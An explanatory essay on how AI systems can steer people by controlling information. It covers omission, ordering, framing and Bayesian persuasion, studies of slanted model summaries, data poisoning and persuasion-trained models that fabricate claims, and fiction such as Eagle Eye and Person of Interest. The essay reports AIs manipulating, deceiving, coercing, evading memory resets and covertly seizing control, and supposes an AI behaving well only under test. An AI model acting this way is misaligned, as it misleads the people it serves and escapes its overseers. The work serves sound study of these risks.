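# How AI systems could steer people by controlling the information they receive

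## How control over information can steer people without force

People learn most of what they know about the world beyond their own surroundings through someone or something else. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page. A search engine puts ten links ahead of millions of others, and a chatbot summarizes a stack of documents in four sentences. Each is an information intermediary, a person or system that stands between people and the sources. Intermediaries do curation, which means choosing which information reaches a person, in what order and in what form. Everyone needs curation because there is far more to read than anyone has time for.

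Steering means moving someone's beliefs or actions in a chosen direction, by any means and no matter who chose the direction. People act on what they believe about the world, so a system that supplies most of their information can steer them without threats or orders. For example, a minister who reads a one-page brief each morning keeps every legal power of the office but makes decisions based on the brief. AI systems now select or summarize much of the information people receive. Some rank the posts in social media feeds. Others use large language models, which are trained on text, to write answers and summaries that users often read instead of opening a source.

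Curation is not inherently harmful, and it can help people more than giving them all the information. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, studied an algorithm that selects a few facts about each case to show a human decision-maker. In their simulation, which used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts for each home individually cut the cost of errors by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts. But their model assumes that the algorithm's designer and the decision-maker want the same outcome. They note that a designer with other aims could deceive people through the choice of facts alone, even if every fact were correct.

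### Persuasion, manipulation, nudging and coercion

Much of the argument about AI and influence depends on terms that everyday speech mixes up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion, the broadest of them, as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence, and deception is the special case in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Nudging changes how choices are arranged, while coercion uses force to reduce the choices available.

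A bank that wants a client to buy one of its funds could try to influence the client in several ways. Explaining the fund's costs, past returns and commission is rational persuasion. Playing on the client's fear of being poor in old age is manipulation, and quoting a return that the fund never earned is deception. Providing a form with the box for the fund already ticked is a nudge. Refusing to renew the client's mortgage unless they buy the fund is coercion.

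Controlling the information people receive can limit their choices much as coercion does, although it falls short of coercion. A job seeker who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it, even though the job is open and nobody has forbidden them to apply.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to think a decision through. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the result is bad for the person. If a bank frightens a client into buying a fund that turns out to be excellent, the client suffers only process harm.

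Whether manipulation requires intent is harder to settle. Akbulut and colleagues define it as deliberate, which fits a salesman better than a ranking algorithm, the program that orders items in a feed or in search results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering by an AI system towards an objective hidden from the user, and notes that it can arise from the way a company trains a model, without any malicious instruction. The user may be equally misled whether or not anyone intended it, but who is responsible depends on where the slant came from.

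### The levers

An intermediary can steer people in several ways. The simplest is to leave facts out, as when an estate agent's listing mentions the garden but not the motorway behind it. An intermediary can also choose the order of the facts, which can influence even a reader who has all of them. A reference letter can open with the candidate's prize or with the candidate's dismissal, and a busy employer may not reach the last paragraph, so putting a fact near the end can be almost the same as omitting it. Finally, an intermediary can choose how to frame a fact. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die.

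Timing means choosing when to release a fact. A company can publish bad results late on a Friday, and a newspaper can report a candidate's tax affairs the day after the vote. Both have disclosed the facts, but at a time when they have less effect. Tailoring means choosing which facts to give each person. A canvasser talks about rents to a young tenant and about pensions to the retired couple next door. Both households hear true things, and neither can easily find out what the other heard. The last lever is inventing, as when a shopkeeper tells a buyer that another customer is coming back at five, though no such customer exists. Inventing gives the intermediary the most freedom but carries the most risk, since a single check can expose it.

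Omission, ordering and framing can steer people without any false statements. Readers tend to treat the facts they see as a fair sample and draw conclusions about the whole, so an unrepresentative selection can mislead them even when every fact in it is true. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, in which the speaker passively withholds information, and from ordinary lying. Checking each sentence for accuracy won't detect paltering, because every sentence is true.

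Language models readily slant information to serve an institution's aim. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six fixed facts about an invented product or proposal, three in its favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. One set of instructions was neutral, and the other gave the model a role and an institution's aim, such as raising enrolment in a health plan. The neutral summary of that plan stated the family's yearly maximum of $8,900 in costs and warned that expenses could be hard to predict. When given the enrolment aim, the model wrote "just $8,900" and described the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net". It also claimed that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported.

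Across 160 such scenarios and twelve model configurations, the summaries included nearly all the unfavourable facts, 99.6% under neutral instructions and 98.5% under the institution's aim. But with the aim, favourable facts came first about 11 percentage points more often in head-to-head comparisons, and the wording leaned towards the aim in all twelve configurations. Human judges did not always notice the difference. For the pairs of summaries that scored as most distorted, they said the version with the aim gave a rosier impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments, compared with 14% for the least distorted pairs.

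The models rarely omitted facts, probably partly because of the study's design. Six facts fit into any summary, so a model has little reason to drop one. Someone who condenses six hundred pages into one has to drop nearly everything, and omission then becomes the strongest way to steer the reader.

### Where a slant comes from

An intermediary has a slant if what it shows favours one side, whatever the cause. The most obvious cause is an instruction from the owner, meaning the company or government that runs the system. The experiment by Giannouris and colleagues indicates that an owner can get a slanted summary without asking for anything dishonest, because their instruction named only an aim and left the means to the model.

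An outsider with no access to a system can also slant it by publishing material that the system will later read. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on data that included false documents. When asked directly, the models chose the planted answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. The effect was much smaller on decisions in a game that drew on the same facts, between 1.7 and 14.4 percentage points, so a model that repeats a falsehood does not always act on it. True material can also slant a system. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that models often accept a rumour that a selection of true fragments only suggests.

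AI systems can slant information even when nobody intends them to. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a measurable result, and the model may reach that result in a way nobody intended. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small language models played the prosecutor in games built from old London criminal trials. A second model played the juror and reported after each of three rounds how likely it was to convict. The reward depended on how far the juror's belief shifted and on the format of the messages, but not on whether they were true. With a juror that started out 10% likely to convict, the average shift achieved by the smaller prosecutor model rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the same training, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than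 six. Some of this fabrication was error, since the trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions as unsupported. Because the juror was also a model, these figures don't measure how far a human jury would have moved.

The remaining possibility is that the AI has a goal of its own, which it acquired in training without any owner or outsider choosing it, and which it pursues by adjusting what it shows people. Such a goal differs from a side effect in how the system behaves when circumstances change. A system with a habit of flattering users would keep doing so even where flattery gained nothing, whereas a system with its own goal would stop and try something else. If it could tell a test from ordinary use, it might also behave well during the test.

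Standard lists of risks put these origins under different headings. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. A person reading the summary cannot tell the origins apart, because the same words, "just $8,900", could come from an instruction by the insurer, marketing copy that someone planted on the web, a reward for pleasing customers, or an aim of the model's own. Distinguishing them requires access to the instructions, the training data and the system's behaviour across many situations.

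### Ten reports, three of them shown

A simple calculation shows how much true information can mislead. Suppose there are ten independent reports on whether a new medicine works, five favourable and five not. Each report had a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the medicine works, and a 1/3 chance if it doesn't. The reader starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it works.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A favourable report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it doubles the odds that the claim is true, while an unfavourable report halves them. Someone who reads all ten reports doubles the odds five times and halves them five times, and so ends where they began, at 50%.

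Now an intermediary shows only three reports, all favourable and unaltered. A reader who assumes there are no others doubles the odds three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%. Three unfavourable reports, also unaltered, would have lowered the same reader's estimate to 11%.

A wary reader knows that ten reports exist and that the intermediary shows three favourable ones whenever it has them. This reader learns only that at least three of the ten are favourable, which was likely anyway:

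- if the claim is true, the chance of at least three favourable reports is 1 − 201/59,049, or 99.7%;
- if it is false, the chance is 1 − 17,664/59,049, or 70.1%.

The odds therefore grow by a factor of 0.997/0.701, or about 1.42, and the belief rises to 1.42/2.42, or about 59%. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| What the reader sees | What the reader assumes | Resulting belief |
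|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | Nothing is missing | 50% |
| Three favourable | Nothing is missing | 89% |
| Three favourable | Ten exist; three favourable ones appear whenever possible | 59% |
| Three favourable | Twenty exist; three favourable ones appear whenever possible | 50.4% |
| Five favourable | Nothing is missing | 97% |
| Five favourable | Ten exist; every favourable one appears and no other | 50% |

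A few items that favour a claim prove less when they are picked from a larger pool, because a large pool will contain some support for almost any claim. An intermediary that draws on the whole web has a very large pool to pick from.

The reader at 89% has not been careless. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that someone who simply averages the visible evidence can be following Bayes's rule exactly, while mistakenly assuming that the selection had nothing to do with the facts. Guo and Spiess distinguish a naive reader, who works out P(claim | visible facts), from a sophisticated one, who works out P(claim | visible facts, and the rule picked these) and so needs to know the selection rule.

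People often fail to correct for missing information even when they know the rule that determines what they see. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of their guess, and added some from the other side only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before they could start. A participant who saw 130 and guessed "above" might then see 110, 130 and 150. The visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must be below 100 and should average 70, so the best estimate is 110.

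Among participants who followed a stable method, 87% either made the full correction or made none. Participants neglected the missing numbers more when the arithmetic got harder, even though those numbers were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half, so many people had not thought of them. This is easier to fix than an inability to correct for them would have been, because a reminder is easy to add.

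Disclosure also helped in conversations with a chatbot. Smith and colleagues had 488 people take advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those whose interface named the chatbot's tactics and incentives as they appeared shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that objective. But the researchers had set the objective themselves, and ordinary users rarely have access to anyone who knows it.

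Even an honest intermediary can have trouble serving both sophisticated and naive readers. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection of information that is best for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, because it conveys part of its message through what it leaves out.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Wariness protects a reader's beliefs better than it protects their decisions. Suppose the wary reader of the ten reports judges many claims, half of them true. In about 85% of cases, the intermediary has three favourable reports to show, and the reader's belief in the claim rises to 59%. In the other 15% it doesn't, and the reader, who understands why three weren't shown, drops to about 1%. The average belief is still 50%, where the reader started. But a reader who acts on any belief above 50% will act in about 85% of cases, compared with 43% if they saw all ten reports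 every time.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far someone can steer another person's decisions by controlling information. In their example, a judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to question and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation. The judge knows exactly which investigation he chose.

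With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 guilty ones and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to therefore has a 30 in 60 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She acquits the other 40, knowing they are innocent. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 are innocent, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

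*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains why this works by starting with the perfect investigation and moving ten innocent defendants into the group that the judge will convict. The chance of guilt in that group falls from 100% to 75%, and she still convicts. The prosecutor can keep adding innocent people until the chance falls to 50%, the lowest at which she will convict. He gains nothing from making her more certain than that, so he gives up the extra certainty to get more convictions.

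Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to her starting belief of 30%. They do if she ends up 50% sure of guilt 60% of the time and 0% sure the other 40%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains whenever the other person would not otherwise take the desired action and a small change in her belief would not change her decision. Bad news then does the sender no harm, because the judge was going to acquit anyway. Many decisions work this way, including whether to vote for a candidate, approve a loan or sign a contract.

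The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone without one, she would have been right in 70 of 100 cases. With the investigation, she is still right in 70, making 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions.

A feed or a chatbot fits this model only partly. Its program follows a rule that was set in advance and applies to every user, much like the prosecutor's design. But few users know the rule, and the program doesn't have to show everything it has, so a wary user must also suspect that some results are hidden. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies this situation and defines the naive belief as the one a receiver would hold if the sender had disclosed every result.

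The two kinds of audience need different protection. Learning that a selection took place helps a naive reader a great deal, as the fall from 89% to 59% shows. The judge already knows everything about the selection, so more disclosure would not help her. A stricter standard would help. If she convicted only at 75%, the prosecutor could add at most ten innocent defendants, and at 90% about three. Ordering a test of her own would help her even more.

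## Early warnings and fiction, including Eagle Eye and Person of Interest

In December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article about a machine that could govern people by knowing more than they did. Hardly any working computers existed then, and France had none. The writer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to the biographical note in Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, published that October, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener compared control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the article among the first public reactions to the book.

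### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle's idea came partly from game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy when the result depends on what others choose. He imagined a machine that would collect facts, such as those about production and markets, combine them with a model of average human psychology, and work out what would probably happen next. It would then look for the best move, as a chess program does. A state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field. *Règne machinal* (2021), by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the full article. In it, Dubarle predicts that the state could leave everyone else a choice between quick ruin and cooperation with its plan merely by playing the game, "sans violence étrangère" (without violence from outside the game).

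Suppose a grain merchant trades against a state that knows the size of every harvest and the stock in every warehouse. He can set any price he likes, but because he knows less than the state, he will lose money on most trades until he follows the state's plan. The state can steer him this way without threatening him or lying to him.

Dubarle doubted that anyone would build the machine soon, because people change their behaviour in response to events, which makes forecasts wrong. His example was the American presidential election a few weeks earlier, in which the Gallup poll had predicted the wrong winner. He saw only two ways to make human affairs stable enough to predict. Either most people would have to be unaware of what was going on, perhaps because the skilled players had dulled their awareness, or they would have to be willing to leave decisions to a few leaders.

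The owner of a governing machine would therefore have a reason to control what the public knows. If the machine forecasts a bread shortage for Friday and people find out, they will buy bread on Thursday and the forecast will be wrong. Dubarle feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice, which he thought would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. He soon became calmer, and by September 1950, as Triclot recounts, he was telling readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government hardly existed and that there was time to think about it.

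### Wiener and the people behind the machine

Wiener (1950) discussed Dubarle's article in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book on the same subject. In the revised edition of 1954, he quotes the article at length and then disagrees about where the danger lies. He feared that one person or group would use the machine to increase their control over everyone else. He didn't expect the machine itself to take control of humanity, because it was far too crude to have purposes of its own. He also feared that political leaders might govern without the machine, through techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had thought of them.

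Wiener believed that something of this kind was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, in the officials who mechanically applied game theory to war and propaganda. He argued that an office, army or company that uses people as cogs is itself a machine.

Wiener had already expressed his concern with owners in *Cybernetics*, the book Dubarle reviewed. There he called control of the means of communication the most important of the forces that destabilise a large society. He argued that profitable newspapers and radio stations drive out unprofitable ones, and that the surviving outlets belong to a small wealthy class and attract people who want power. Advertisers and political parties were using audience ratings and opinion polls to learn which messages would sell a cigarette or a candidate.

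Wiener thought these persuaders were still far from perfect, because most people judge sensibly about things they can see for themselves. A villager knows whether the road needs mending and which neighbour cheats, but learns about national politics from a local paper that buys its national news and political opinions ready-made. Wiener's remark implies that curation has the most power over matters people cannot check by looking.

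Wiener worried first about the people who would use the machine, but he did not think good intentions would be enough. He compared a machine that makes decisions but cannot learn with the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants wishes literally. A father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener thought a machine that can learn was closer to the spirit in the bottle from the *Thousand and One Nights*, because it need not make the decisions its owner would have made. He was confident that no machine would seek control for itself, but only because the machines of his day were so primitive, so his view is less reassuring about more capable ones.

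The French civil servant Lucien Kalfon returned to Dubarle's phrase in a 1980 *Le Monde* article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. The average French person already appeared in about 200 automated files by then. Kalfon argued that governing machines do not influence anyone by themselves, because people always choose the questions. He worried more that officials would hide behind the machine and stop taking responsibility for how they used it.

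### Asimov's helpful machines

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950, four Machines run the economy of the 2050s, one for each region of the world. They have no police or army. They tell executives what to produce and how much, and the executives nearly always comply because doing so is profitable. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, is investigating some small failures. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is two months late and a mercury mine is in trouble. Deseret News (2026), in an article on Asimov's robot stories, points out that many of the people harmed by these errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that wants people to take back control.

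Byerley suspects that the Society's members are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that disobedience would not work. The Machine uses each departure from its advice as data, and can then distort its next answer just enough that the executive, by disobeying it, does what the Machine wanted.

Suppose a factory manager always makes 10% less than the Machine recommends. To get 100 tonnes, the Machine can recommend 111, and the manager will believe he has used his own judgement. To make him fail, it can recommend 120, and he will make 108 tonnes, eight too many. Discounting a source's advice is a good defence only as long as the source doesn't know the size of the discount.

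The Machines use no violence. Their opponents lose a post or a company and find other work. Only Byerley proposes force, by outlawing the Society and barring its members from responsible jobs. Calvin believes that the Machines are protecting themselves because humanity would suffer without them, and that they hide this because knowing it would make people unhappy. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors earlier in the story, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation".

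Calvin admits that she is guessing. Byerley's theory, that executives ignored good advice and got bad results, would explain the same failures. This difficulty is realistic, because someone who sees only a system's output cannot easily tell a mistake from a plan. The story is less realistic about outsiders who feed a system false data. One of Byerley's deputies assures him that a Machine would reject any figure that clashed with the rest, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. The language models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false documents were much easier to mislead.

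In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), a single computer, Multivac, holds data on every citizen and predicts crimes so that the police can prevent them. When it forecasts a crime by a man named Joseph Manners, the police confine him to his home without telling him what he is supposed to be planning. His sixteen-year-old son Ben asks Multivac how to get him released, and it gives him exact instructions that end with closing a lever that would put Multivac out of action for months. Multivac had predicted its own destruction, and it had arranged the whole affair because it wanted to die.

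Multivac cannot lie, so it steers people with accurate answers. It warns the officials about the father, whose arrest gives the son a reason to ask for help, and it tells the son to pull a lever without saying what the lever does. Only the police use force in the story. The human staff also withhold information. They leave the worst predicted crime off the list they give their chief, so he knows less about the danger than his subordinates do.

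### A machine that filters the world's information

Asimov's machines control an economy and a police force, while the AI in *Metal Gear Solid 2: Sons of Liberty*, a 2001 Konami video game by the Japanese designer Hideo Kojima, controls information. The Patriots, a secret group that rules the United States, built this AI, GW, to filter the world's digital information and decide what spreads and what disappears. The player plays Raiden, a young soldier sent to rescue the president from terrorists at an offshore plant. Raiden gets his orders by radio from a colonel he trusts.

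Late in the game he learns that the voice on the radio belongs to the AI, and that the mission is an exercise to test how far a staged situation can control what a person does. The AI defends itself by arguing that digital networks overload people by preserving every rumour and half-truth, and that people retreat into groups that agree with them, so someone has to select what deserves to survive. It says its aim is to create context instead of controlling content, which is a fair description of curation.

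The AI can easily steer Raiden while all his information about events comes from one voice. Once he discovers that the AI has been controlling what he knows, he refuses to go on, so it coerces him instead by threatening to let a child die unless he fights one last duel. The child's mother, Olga, had helped him.

### Eagle Eye

D. J. Caruso's 2008 thriller *Eagle Eye* borrows loosely from "All the Troubles of the World". ARIIA, a secret Pentagon computer, gathers intelligence from phones, cameras and records and advises the military about threats. At the start of the film, American forces have followed a suspected terrorist leader to a village in Balochistan. ARIIA is not confident that he is the right man and recommends calling off the strike. The defence secretary agrees, but the president orders the attack anyway. The dead turn out to be civilians, and revenge bombings against Americans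 follow.

Until this point ARIIA has left decisions to the people it advises. It now concludes that the president and his government are a threat to the American public. It cites the passage in the Declaration of Independence on the people's right to abolish a destructive government, and sets out to kill the president and most of those in line to succeed him. It plans for the defence secretary, who had accepted its advice, to take over. But Ethan Shaw, an Air Force officer who worked with ARIIA, has put a biometric lock on the plan. ARIIA arranges his death in traffic and then recruits his identical twin Jerry, a copy-shop worker in Chicago, to open the lock.

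ARIIA's other recruit is Rachel Holloman, whose young son Sam is travelling to Washington to play the trumpet with his school band. ARIIA has an explosive crystal set into a necklace for Rachel and a trigger hidden in Sam's trumpet. The trigger will set off the bomb at a certain note when the band plays the national anthem for the president in the Capitol.

ARIIA treats the people it needs in quite different ways:

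| Person or group | What ARIIA does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI agents | Puts about $750,000 in Jerry's bank account and bomb materials in his flat for them to find | Deception through planted evidence |
| Jerry | Phones to warn him that the FBI is seconds away, and then gives him orders | Coercion, since he must obey or face arrest for terrorism |
| Rachel, on the journey | Threatens to kill her son | Coercion |
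| Rachel, at the Capitol | Gives her the necklace without telling her that it is a bomb | Omission |
| Pursuing police | Changes traffic lights and moves cranes to block them | Physical control |

Most of the film shows coercion and physical control. ARIIA uses phones and electronic signs mainly to deliver orders. It calls a stranger's phone with an instruction for Jerry and uses a sign to direct him. He and Rachel soon know that a hostile caller can control almost anything electrical, and they obey out of fear, not because they are misled about their situation. When another unwilling helper tries to walk away, ARIIA kills him by bringing down a power line.

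Curation has more effect on the FBI. The agents correctly observe a large deposit and a flat full of weapons, and reasonably conclude that Jerry is a terrorist. They don't know that ARIIA chose what they would find. ARIIA doesn't need to threaten them, because hunting Jerry is their job.

ARIIA's best chance to steer anyone may have come before the plot began, when the president had to decide on the strike from a report he could not check. An adviser set on stopping the strike could have opened with the mourners in the village and the likelihood of revenge, and left out any evidence that the man was the right target. ARIIA instead gave its honest assessment, and the president ordered the strike anyway. The film warns about a machine that resorts to violence when people overrule it, but people would seldom overrule a machine that chose its evidence well.

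### Person of Interest

Jonathan Nolan created *Person of Interest*, which ran for 103 episodes on the American network CBS from 2011 to 2016. It began as a crime drama and became a story about two rival AIs with access to the same surveillance. The AIs differ largely in what each tells people and in who then decides what to do.

Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, built the first of them, the Machine, for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It watches cameras and reads electronic communications to predict terrorism. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch receives those cases, and he and John Reese, a former CIA officer, try to prevent the murders.

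For each case, the Machine gives Finch only a social security number. It belongs to someone who may turn out to be the victim or the killer. Finch and Reese have to follow the person, look for a motive and make up their own minds, and they often start with the wrong idea. This is inefficient, but it removes most of the ways an intermediary could steer them, such as portraying a suspect as a monster, putting the worst evidence first or inventing a witness.

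The Machine still chooses which numbers to give, and the series treats this as a problem. In the third-season episode "Death Benefit", it sends the number of a congressman whose support will help bring the rival AI into operation. The team comes to believe that the Machine wants them to kill him. Finch refuses, the congressman lives, and the rival comes online soon afterwards. The team could refuse because the Machine had only directed their attention to the congressman and left the decision to them.

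The Machine does not always keep to these limits. Finch has set it to erase its memories every night, so it invents a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, whose company pays clerks to type the memories back in each day without knowing what they are typing. Later it gives instructions directly to Root, a hacker who joins the team. In flashbacks to 2001, one early version lies to Finch about a change to its own code, and another tries to suffocate him.

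The rival AI, Samaritan, began as a government project that Congress cancelled, and it ends up with Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm run by a former British spy named John Greer. Its users can direct it at any target they choose. Greer stages a bombing and lets an anti-surveillance group take the blame, and a frightened senator, misled by the false evidence, gives Samaritan access to the government's surveillance feeds. When Samaritan then asks Greer for his commands, he asks for its commands instead, and it changes from a tool its owner uses on other people into a machine with its own aims.

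Samaritan steers officials by supplying the information they work from. A senior intelligence official known as Control believes she is in charge of the programme, but Samaritan directs her by telling her who is dangerous, and her operatives go after them. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, an interview from the fourth season, Nolan describes an episode that shows Samaritan's links to the White House and how Control's people act on what Samaritan tells them. Control keeps her rank and legal powers for most of the season. She grows uneasy but can do little to check Samaritan's account, because nobody else has its access to the evidence. When she confronts Greer in the season finale, Samaritan's operatives take her captive.

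The fourth-season episode "Prophets" extends this to an election. Simon Lee, a pollster for the governor of New York, predicts that his candidate will win by 52% to 48%, but the result is the reverse, and Michelle Perez becomes governor-elect. Everyone accepts the result except Simon, who is sure it was rigged. Finch's team discovers that Samaritan rigged it by erasing data. Samaritan's assassin then kills Perez, who collapses in public, and her little-known running mate, Nick Dawson, becomes governor, with Greer soon at his side.

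Samaritan falsifies the count in this election and kills the winner, but it doesn't change any voter's mind, so the episode is much more about fraud and murder than persuasion. Control over information matters afterwards, because the public, the parties and the defeated governor all act on a false result that looks official. Simon is a danger to Samaritan because his poll independently measured what voters wanted. To save Simon's life, Finch completes the deception by falsely convincing him that his numbers were wrong, after which Samaritan no longer treats him as a threat.

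The two AIs eventually meet, each speaking through a human, and argue about whether people do better with free will or with firm guidance. The series presents the Machine as the better of the two, partly because of its character. Root tells Finch that the difference between the machines is Finch himself, who taught his to care about people. Viewers can see that this is true, but citizens in the story would have to trust either machine without knowing how it made its choices. Limiting the Machine's output to a bare number is a better safeguard than its good character, because the limit would still constrain a machine that had turned bad.

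### A takeover that most people never notice

In the io9 interview, Nolan says that while public figures warn about future AI, he likes to ask "What if it already happened?" He and fellow producer Greg Plageman wanted to portray a takeover that most people would not know about. Nolan reasons that humans used to see gods behind the weather and have since learned that it is only weather, so they would be slow to suspect hidden control of markets or politics if it were fairly subtle. The two AIs would fight through small teams of loyal humans while everyone else saw only chaos.

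This explains why people might miss such a takeover, but it gives no reason to think one has happened. To an ordinary observer, a world with a perfectly hidden AI would look the same as a world without one, so neither calm nor chaos is evidence of a hidden one. "Prophets" suggests that it's better to compare what the system reports with a measurement it doesn't control.

Nolan says that Samaritan can also be quite open when it wants to send a message to those in power, and Plageman mentions that it can crash the stock market and stop crime for a day. Such an event can mislead the public, who see only a strange day in the news, while threatening officials who know about Samaritan by showing what it could do to them.

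### Later series and films

Nolan returned to the subject with Lisa Joy in the third season of *Westworld* (2020), in which an AI called Rehoboam uses personal data to plan people's lives. It keeps a veteran named Caleb from better jobs because it predicts that he will kill himself, and the people it cannot predict go to secret facilities for forced treatment. Riots break out when everyone receives their own file. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity falsifies whatever passes through a computer. It shows a Russian submarine crew a nonexistent enemy vessel, and the torpedo they fire at it comes back and sinks them. It imitates a colleague's voice in the hero's earpiece. American intelligence staff retype their archives on paper to keep them out of its reach. In the second film it moves from deception to force by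 taking over the world's nuclear weapons.

### The pull of a good plot

These stories correctly show that people in authority can lose control of a decision while keeping every formal power over it. Control gives the orders until she is captured, and the submarine captain decides when to fire. The stories also show the value of a source that the machine cannot reach, such as a pollster's own figures or a paper archive.

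These stories are less reliable about the number of machines, since most feature a single AI that sees nearly everything. In Eagle Eye, ARIIA even reconstructs a conversation in a sealed room from the vibrations in a cup of coffee. Real readers get information through several intermediaries with different owners and faults, and can compare a chatbot's answer with a newspaper or a friend. That protection fails if the systems share a slant, which can happen without one AI controlling them, for example because they learned from the same documents.

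Fiction also tends to give the machine a clear intention. The heroes uncover a plan that explains everything that went wrong. The prosecutor model that Wei and colleagues trained invented evidence without any such plan, and an investigator looking for one could easily have missed the cause.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" to describe how films and novels distort people's sense of which futures are likely. A scenario that would make a dull film seems less probable than it is. Nolan and Plageman told io9 that they tried to keep the war between the AIs in Person of Interest from becoming too abstract and to keep the show's realistic crime-fighting in New York. A weekly crime drama needs a victim and a chase, which may be one reason Samaritan so often sends an assassin when a slanted report would achieve the same goal.

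Vivid detail also makes a plot easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story depends on five conditions, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have been met, the chance of meeting all five is about 3%. *Eagle Eye* depends on far more than five, including an identical twin and a bomb triggered by a trumpet. The low odds of that plot don't make simpler forms of steering unlikely. For example, an insurer's summary that calls a yearly cost "just $8,900" requires only a company with something to sell and customers who don't read the full terms.

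## Ranked feeds and search results, 2010 to 2026

Samaritan chooses what officials learn as part of a plan, but the algorithms that order real social media feeds and search results mostly have no political aim. Companies design feeds largely to increase engagement (how much people click, reply, share and keep reading) and search engines to return pages that fit the query. Either can still favour one side in politics without anyone intending it. Since 2010, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much this changes what people think.

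### How a ranking algorithm works

A ranking algorithm for a feed starts with a pool of candidate items, such as new posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from strangers. It predicts how likely the user is to react to each one, based on what this user and similar users did before. It then multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results to get a score, and puts the posts in order of score. For a feed that counts only likes and replies, the formula is:

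score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose three posts are competing for a reader's attention, and a like always has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A report that the local school will close | 15% | 3% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
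| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

A reader who looks at only two posts sees the photo and the school report under the first weighting, but the insult and the photo under the second. The insult overtakes the report once a reply is worth more than about 1.4 likes. An engineer might raise the weight on replies to encourage conversation, without wanting anyone to see more insults or miss the school news, but an owner who wanted to promote the insult could make the same change.

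Order matters just as much in search. The first three results received 62.3% of clicks and the first page 88.6%, according to figures from February 2017 cited by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). Search engines now often place an AI summary above the first result.

### The filter bubble

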